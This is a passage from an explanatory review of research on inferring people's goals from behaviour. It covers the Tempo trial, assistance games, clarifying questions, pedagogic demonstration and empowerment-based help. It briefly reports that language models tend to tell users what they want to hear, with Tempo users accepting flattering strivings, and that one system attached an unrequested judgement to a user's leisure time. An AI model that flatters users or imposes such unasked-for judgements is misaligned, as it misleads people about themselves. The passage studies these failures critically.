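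The model proposes activities from these actions and compares them with the ones it already has. It may match a proposed activity to an existing one, use it to revise or merge existing ones, or add it as a new activity that stays provisional until it recurs. The model then drafts strivings from the activities and reviews the draft, combining duplicates and splitting any that are too broad. The user can correct everything above the level of operations, and Tempo keeps those corrections in later rounds.

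In a trial, 14 people used Tempo for a week and then rated the strivings it had produced. Accuracy averaged 1.25 on a scale from −3 to +3, and 80% of the strivings scored at least 1. The researchers also ran two reduced versions on the same screenshots. One kept the four levels but worked without the user's answers to the questions. The other had neither, and inferred strivings directly from its descriptions of the screen. In both versions, 79% of strivings scored at least 1, so neither feature made much difference by this measure.

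The features helped in other ways. With the questionnaire, 87% of strivings scored at least 1 for reflecting the person's priorities, compared with 73% without it. The four levels made the whole set of strivings more representative of the person's life. Participants also rated whether each set reflected what mattered to them and not just what they happened to do, which comes closest to measuring whether Tempo had found people's ends. The average was 0.07 for the version without levels, 0.79 for the version with levels but no questionnaire, and 0.57 for the full system. The levels clearly helped, but even 0.79 is only mildly positive on a scale that goes up to 3.

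One participant was making a computer game. The simplest version of the system inferred that he was refining how the game's impacts felt. The version with levels but no questionnaire inferred that he wanted to create interactive story worlds with AI, and the full version inferred that he wanted a professional identity beyond his degree course. All three could be true, since each goal might be a means to the next, but the screenshots alone don't show whether he had the broader ones. The questionnaire could also mislead the system. Another participant had to point out that they were not moving into a software engineering career.

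Sapkota and colleagues argue that more data or better models can't always settle such questions, because the same actions can serve different goals. They imagine somebody who works out whether they can afford to move to a new city and messages their partner about its schools. This person may want a stable home for a growing family, or to leave a community where they no longer feel they belong. To tell which, Tempo would need to see them make a choice that depends on the goal, such as whether to pursue an affordable house near a good school in their old neighbourhood. Most weeks don't include such a choice, and the person may make it in a conversation that never appears on a screen.

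### What counts as the true goal?

A goal-inference score is only as reliable as the answers used as the standard. The studies get these answers in different ways, and each method can produce wrong answers.

| Source of the "true" goal | Where researchers used it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A script | Veerabadran and colleagues' glasses | The actor's real goal was to follow the script |
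| The person's narration | GUIDE | People mention only what they notice and can put into words |
| Other people's reading of the video | EgoIntent and SERUM | Viewers may share the model's mistaken assumptions |
| Reactions to offers of help | Coco | Somebody may accept or refuse help for reasons unrelated to the inferred goal |
| The person's later recognition | Behavior Latticing and Tempo | A false statement may be plausible or flattering |

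Asking people whether they recognise their deep motivations in a machine's description can be an unreliable test, even though they ought to know best. People readily recognise themselves in descriptions that would fit almost anyone, a tendency psychologists call the *Barnum effect*. If a machine told the porter that she goes the long way round because she cares about her patients, she might well agree, even if she had started doing it to avoid the ward sister.

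Sapkota and colleagues acknowledge this problem, along with the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Several of their participants accepted strivings without checking the evidence because they found the strivings validating. One person who tried the older system of user models praised it by suggesting that people use it instead of asking for zodiac signs, but people also recognise themselves in horoscopes.

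To interpret the ratings, we would need to know how often people accept false statements about themselves. Suppose they accept 90% of true statements and 70% of false but plausible ones. A system that is wrong half the time would then have 80% of its statements accepted, which is about what Tempo achieved. Comparing several systems' statements about the same person doesn't reveal the real acceptance rates. Researchers could estimate them by mixing in statements that a system had written about somebody else.

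Flattery can't explain everything, because some of the strivings Tempo inferred named particular projects that wouldn't fit a stranger, such as turning one participant's startup into a working business. But this is better evidence that Tempo identified what the person was doing than why they were doing it. Zhao and colleagues also ran a more practical test, in which 12 other people rated actions that an AI agent offered to take for them. Actions based on inferred motivations scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing the person's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on the task, and the two kinds were equally useful in the short term. The inferred motivations therefore seem to have some value, although participants again judged their own needs.

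People may also be poor judges of why they act. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the traditional view that people have privileged access to their own mental states. Critics of that view, who cite work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson among others, think people infer their own states much as they infer other people's. If the critics are right, someone who recognises a striving may only be finding it plausible, as an outside observer would. One of Tempo's participants, asked to correct a wrong striving, said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself".

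Being watched can also change how people behave. During Tempo's trial, one participant worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp. A system that learns from such a week may describe the people participants would like to be, and participants may be especially pleased to recognise themselves in that description.

### Does knowledge of human life supply the right assumptions?

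Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner needs assumptions about people's goals and mistakes, and vision-language models might supply them. Writing these assumptions by hand is impractical for most jobs, but the models have learned a lot from what people say about their reasons. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's method, a vision-language model doesn't need an engineer to list the ward as a feature, and it might mention the sleeping patients without prompting.

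There is good evidence that these models have many of the assumptions people use. They identify immediate goals far more often than chance, without any training on the person they are watching. Once someone points out a mistake, they can also draw sensible conclusions about it. From the video alone, GPT-4o caught 35% of the moments when GUIDE's novices needed help. When Yang and colleagues also told it the user's state, such as frustration, it caught 86%. Some of this gain may come from the labeling, since the researchers based the labels for both the user's state and the need for help largely on the same narration. Still, the gain suggests that GPT-4o's main difficulty was recognizing that people were stuck, rather than knowing what being stuck means.

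The evidence that the assumptions are right is weaker, especially for deeper goals. Zhao and colleagues' system inferred that one man's evenings of cooking with friends competed with his research, and treated this as a problem. He agreed that they competed but not that anything was wrong, though he briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray. The system had added a view about how much a researcher ought to work that it could not have learned from the recordings. Tempo made a different kind of error with messages that one of its developers wrote about research paperwork. It interpreted them as an effort to build a professional reputation, when the developer was just doing the paperwork.

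That second error may result partly from the design. Both systems have to produce motivations at the top level, so they tend to produce one whether or not the evidence supports it. Amin and Singh's learner also had to assume that the person wanted something, but it didn't generate a persuasive written explanation of what that was.

General knowledge also describes some people better than others. Tempo's participants were comfortable with AI tools and spent much of the day at a computer, which Sapkota and colleagues acknowledge may have made them more receptive. Even for these participants, the system did better when it had facts about the individual's life. General knowledge of what porters usually want may be little help in inferring what a particular porter wants.

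Existing tests are not well suited to measuring how much this matters, because their designers favoured goals that a viewer could guess. Veerabadran and colleagues used people's success at guessing the scripted goals as evidence that the goals were correct, and Pan and colleagues' reviewers checked that the video supported each description. These precautions are sensible for a fair test, but they leave out people whose reasons differ from what their work suggests, such as the porter who wrongly believes that the shorter corridor is shut. A vision-language model would probably misread her as her colleagues do, and graders who had seen only the same video would probably mark its answer correct.

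## What do asking, teaching and correction add to watching?

A machine that watches film of the porter may never discover that she believes the shorter corridor is shut, but a colleague could find out in seconds by asking her. In most of the methods described so far, the demonstrator acts as though nobody were watching. A demonstrator who knows that a machine is learning from her, and wants it to succeed, can also show it things, answer its questions and correct its mistakes.

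### Showing a task and doing it

A person cooking chicken for dinner washes their hands and carries on, but a person teaching a beginner makes sure the beginner sees the hand-washing. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use this example to introduce a model of teaching by demonstration. Their learner watches a path j and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each reward function R is, assuming that the person is simply doing the task. The teacher anticipates this and chooses a path according to what the learner would conclude from it:

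P(teacher shows j | R) ∝ P(learner infers R | j)ᵏ

As k increases, the teacher more reliably picks the most informative path, which may not be the best path for the task.

Suppose a learner thinks the porter is equally likely to care only about speed (goal A) or to also give passing the ward a penalty of 4 (goal B). Her usual detour, which adds two minutes, makes B about 7.4 times as likely as A. On another trip, avoiding the ward would add six minutes, and she would normally walk past it because the extra walking bothers her more than the noise. If she makes that detour anyway, B becomes about 48 times as likely as A, because somebody who cared only about speed would almost never go that way.

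Ho and colleagues found that people adjust their behaviour when they teach. In their first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid towards one of three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the other earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. The second group more often took the route that revealed the goal early, even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway. For the two goals where such a route existed, the second group took it in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

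In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either harmless or lost them 2 points. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were teaching walked on harmless coloured tiles when they could have used plain ones, and sometimes went back and forth between two colours. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, but won about as many points because there was no penalty for extra steps. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching, learned the tiles' values more accurately from the teachers' paths than from the others'.

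Machines can learn to teach in this way too. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) gives the example of a green block beside a red one, with a blue block further away. A teacher who wants blue next to green could move the blue block to the pair, but the learner might think the goal was to put blue next to red. Moving the green block to the blue one avoids the confusion.

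Researchers trained a simulated robot to arrange three blocks in 35 ways and gave it an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from its movements. When they chose pairs of goals that a single arrangement could satisfy, this robot's demonstrations failed to separate the two goals in 9% of cases, compared with 64% for a robot trained without the extra reward. They could also train the learner this way, which made its movements easier to interpret and made it better at interpreting the teacher's.

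| Robots with the extra training | Goals inferred correctly, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals inferred correctly, 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31% | 75% |
| Teacher only | 50% | 80% |
| Learner only | 61% | 76% |
| Both | 69% | 85% |

The training helped most when demonstrations were scarce, as they usually are when a person has to provide them. But the two robots shared a fixed list of goals, which a robot learning from a porter would not have, and the teacher told the learner whether each guess was right.

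### A game with a shared score

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats teaching and learning as a single problem. It identifies two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward function and adopt it. First, a robot that sees somebody wanting coffee every morning should bring them coffee, but adopting their reward function would make it want coffee itself. Second, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot to make it.

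"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game between a human and a robot. Both see the situation and each other's actions, and both receive the human's reward. That reward depends on one or more numbers, θ, that only the human knows, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible θ. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both have a reason to, because the robot's ignorance lowers the reward they share.

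Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best way to do a task for oneself is not always the best way to demonstrate it. In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot, assuming she had considered only those items, would conclude that θ was between 0 and 0.5. Following Ramachandran and Amir's rule, it would act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 at the true θ. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1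 on the robot's. In the best solution to the game, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

They also compared the two kinds of demonstration on a grid with 500 random reward functions. A demonstrator acting for itself went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. One that took the robot's learning into account also visited other good places, and the robot did better on all three measures. Both demonstrators were computer programs, but Ho and colleagues' experiments suggest that people would also adapt their demonstrations to help a learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect this from experienced users.

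### A test with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Games of this kind are now usually called *assistance games*. For years, researchers could solve only tiny ones, with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a version of Minecraft, a player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each incorrect one.

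A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this because it had to learn to predict the house and help build it at the same time. Most of its early attempts to help lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two jobs. A neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the player will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to look ahead and compare possible actions, much as a chess program does.

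The assistant practised with simulated players, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to choose a model of how players behave, and they tried eight. Models that treated players as nearly optimal, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality, predicted real people badly and produced the worst assistants. The most useful model combined planning with imitation of five people the researchers had recorded. A simulated player of this kind needed 179 building actions with the assistant's help and 245 without it, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%.

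Sixteen people each built a house five times. After a practice round, they worked alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human, in varying order. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

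These results show that a machine can infer a complicated goal while a person is still working towards it. But the goal was a finished object that the player could see on the screen, and the assistant had trained on many similar houses. The study didn't test whether an assistant could work out why someone was building something.

### Corrections and commentary

Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case, it built some walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, AssistanceZero inferred the right height and removed the rest. A correction is informative because the person has seen what the machine was about to do and preferred something else.

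A person can also correct a robot physically. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) cites 2017 work by Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues on how robots could learn objectives from physical contact with people. Suppose the porter's robot starts down the shorter corridor and she takes hold of it and turns it round. This is strong evidence against goal A, since somebody who knew the corridor was open and cared only about speed would have let the robot go on. But it doesn't separate B from C, the hypothesis that she cares only about speed and wrongly believes the corridor is shut. Under C she would also turn the robot round, to save it from a dead end. The robot can learn something from the absence of a correction only if she was watching.

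Spoken commentary can cover things that never happen during the demonstration. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' coffee example, the person might explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate. Anthropic's advice to narrate recordings has a similar purpose. A learner can treat a remark as one more action, as Ying and colleagues' model did with requests to a robot. If the porter says "still shut, I suppose" as she passes the junction, C becomes much more probable. But people mostly mention what they think the listener doesn't know, and a porter who is sure everybody knows the corridor is shut has no reason to say so.

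### Choosing what to ask

The robot can ask questions as well as watch. After three detours, a learner that began with equal probabilities for B and C gives C about 59% and B about 41%. Asking "Is the shorter corridor open?" would help it decide between them because the two hypotheses predict different answers, whereas she would answer "Which way should I go?" by recommending the longer corridor in either case. Suppose she says what she believes 95% of the time and otherwise mishears or misspeaks. A yes would then raise the probability of B to about 93%, and a no would raise the probability of C to about 97%. The robot couldn't get this evidence from any number of ordinary trips, and asking doesn't require the hospital to rearrange any corridors.

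A common rule is for the machine to ask whichever question will most reduce its uncertainty, and to stop once it is confident enough. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) argues that the machine should instead consider whether the answer would improve what it does next enough to be worth the user's trouble.

The robot knows that the shorter corridor is open. Taking it would leave the porter two minutes better off under C and the equivalent of two minutes worse off under B. Without asking, the robot takes the shorter corridor because C is more probable, and it loses an average of 0.41 × 2, or about 0.8 minutes. After asking, it will be wrong only 5% of the time and lose an average of about 0.1 minutes. Asking therefore saves about 0.7 minutes on the first trip alone, and the robot should ask if the question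 will take less of her time than that. If tonight's trolley is too wide for the shorter corridor, her answer would be just as informative but wouldn't change the route.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system uses a language model to propose what the user might want, imagine the user's answers and estimate how much each would help. On a benchmark of household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did better than a version that always asked. When users could easily correct the system after it acted, it often estimated that asking first had no advantage. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt in this way, and the more they reasoned, the fewer clarifications they asked for. Language models played the users in these tests, so the results don't show how patient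 or clear real people would be.

Acting first and waiting for a correction is a poor plan for the porter's robot, because the porter can't undo the mistake once the robot has woken the patients. The calculation also looks only one question ahead. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question can be worth asking because its answer makes a later question useful. For example, the robot might first ask whether the detour is related to the ward, and only then ask whether the porter would still take the detour on the ward sister's night off.

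### When the learner sees a lesson that isn't there

If people choose their demonstrations to be informative, a learner could do better still by taking this into account, but it might be wrong about whether they are teaching. Milli and Dragan call a learner *literal* if it assumes the person is just doing the task, and *pedagogic* if it assumes they are teaching.

In their example, a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass. A person who knows that grass is allowed, and isn't teaching, is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement. A teacher would always choose the grass, to make the point. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person on the pavement. A literal robot gives a two-thirds probability to the grass being forbidden, while a pedagogic robot is certain of it, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If the grass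 is allowed and the person isn't teaching, she will take the pavement half the time, and the pedagogic robot will then be certain and wrong.

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any task where the person and the robot share a score, wrongly assuming that the person is teaching is at least as bad as wrongly assuming that she isn't. With a literal robot, which assumes she isn't teaching, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, provided that her teaching actually helps that robot. If she isn't teaching, a literal robot is by definition the best response to her, so a pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching, can't do better. A teacher with a literal robot therefore does at least as well as a non-teacher with a pedagogic one.

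The condition in the first step matters. If a literal robot had to estimate the porter's penalty for the ward instead of choosing between A and B, it would take her six-minute detour at face value and infer that the penalty was probably more than 6. If the porter understood how the robot learned, she would choose a different demonstration.

Milli and Dragan tested both kinds of robot on the data from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. As expected, the pedagogic robot did badly with people who weren't teaching. More surprisingly, it did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that people don't all teach as the model assumes. Only 70% of the people in the teaching group were described better by the teaching model than by the ordinary one. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's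 accuracy fell to 90%, which explains only part of its poor performance with real people.

Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted the teachers' actions better didn't help either. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. It may better predict actions that would have revealed the goal anyway, while misjudging the ambiguous ones. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' guarantee, which limits the error in the inferred goal but doesn't mean that every improvement in prediction will reduce it. For now, the literal assumption seems safer unless designers have good evidence about how their users teach.

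### Requests and answers depend on beliefs too

Instructions to the robot can also rest on false beliefs. Suppose the porter tells it to use the longer corridor because she thinks its motor is noisy, when it is actually silent. If the robot obeys, it will make a pointless detour every night.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, study this problem with a household robot. A user asks it for tea and suggests fetching a ladder, climbing it, taking the good tea leaves from the top of the cupboard and brewing them. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. If the robot ignored the plan and just made tea, it would use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. The request didn't mention quality, and asking "Is tea all you want?" wouldn't help much, because people don't think to mention what they take for granted, such as that tea should contain water.

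The robot instead works out what would have happened if the user's beliefs about the robot had been true. In the tea example, there would be tea made with good leaves, and the robot would have used a ladder. The robot treats a result as more likely to be part of the goal if wanting that result would explain why the user's plan was so long. It then asks about particular results, such as whether the user cares that it used the ladder, until it finds an acceptable plan or learns that there isn't one. This took 4.2 questions on average in the tea example.

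Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried the method on 25 standard planning problems. In 13 of them the robot didn't need to ask anything, because it could achieve everything the user expected without knowing which parts mattered. The method assumes that the robot already knows the user's beliefs about it and that the user answers truthfully. In the experiments, a program supplied the beliefs and the answers. A real robot would have to learn those beliefs from the user's words and behaviour, which is much the same problem as separating B from C.

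Answers are behaviour too, so a learner needs a behavioural model to interpret them. People readily accept flattering accounts of their motives, as some of Tempo's users did. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the porter would say she makes the detour for the patients' sake if that is true, and an 80% chance that she would say so if she is really avoiding the ward sister. Her answer then multiplies the odds that she does it for the patients by only about 1.2. Without such a model, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to her answers as much as to her route.

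Asking still helps because it relies on different assumptions. To infer a goal from the porter's route, the learner must assume that she knows which corridors are open. If it asks her about the corridor, it only has to assume that she understands the question and says what she believes. Her answer would then reveal the false belief that makes her route misleading. Answers about facts are also easier to interpret than answers about motives, since she has less reason to flatter herself about a corridor and the hospital can check whether she is right.

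### Helping without inferring a goal

A machine might be able to help people without knowing what they want, by giving them more control over what happens. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed this approach, and Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, extended it to larger problems. Both use a measure called *empowerment*. In Myers and colleagues' version, it is the mutual information between a person's action now and the state of the world later:

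I(action; later state)

Empowerment measures how much somebody could learn about the outcome from knowing the action. If two corridors lead to different places and the porter uses each half the time, her choice carries one bit of information about where she ends up. If somebody locks one corridor, it carries none. A robot that maximises her empowerment would keep doors unlocked and trolleys out of her way, whatever she was trying to do.

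Myers and colleagues prove that increasing empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum on people's average reward if people are Boltzmann-rational, look far enough ahead, and have goals spread evenly over all possible states. They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate people. In a cramped kitchen, the cook and the assistant together scored 91 with this method, compared with 39 when the assistant inferred a reward function and 69 when it moved at random. The method also scored highest in two other kitchens, by smaller margins. But the assistant that inferred a reward function is a weak comparison because it did worse than random movement, and the researchers didn't test their own assistant with real people.

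Without knowing the porter's goal, the robot can't act for her when she isn't there. If she sends it to theatre alone, empowerment gives it no particular reason to avoid the ward. Treating all goals as equally likely also ignores what anybody would assume about a hospital porter, such as that she would rather deliver trolleys than block the lift with them. People sometimes want fewer options, too. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which will limit where they can go on holiday. An assistant that tried to maximise their options might get in their way.

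Giving one person more control can take control away from others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, an assistant and a bystander in small artificial worlds where boxes could block the way.

The assistant learned to increase the user's empowerment, and in 27 to 96% of these worlds, the bystander ended up with less control than if the assistant had followed a reference policy, such as moving at random. The percentage varied with the conditions, especially what the assistant was trying to maximise. In the hospital, a robot that held the lift for the porter all night would give her more control and the nurses less.
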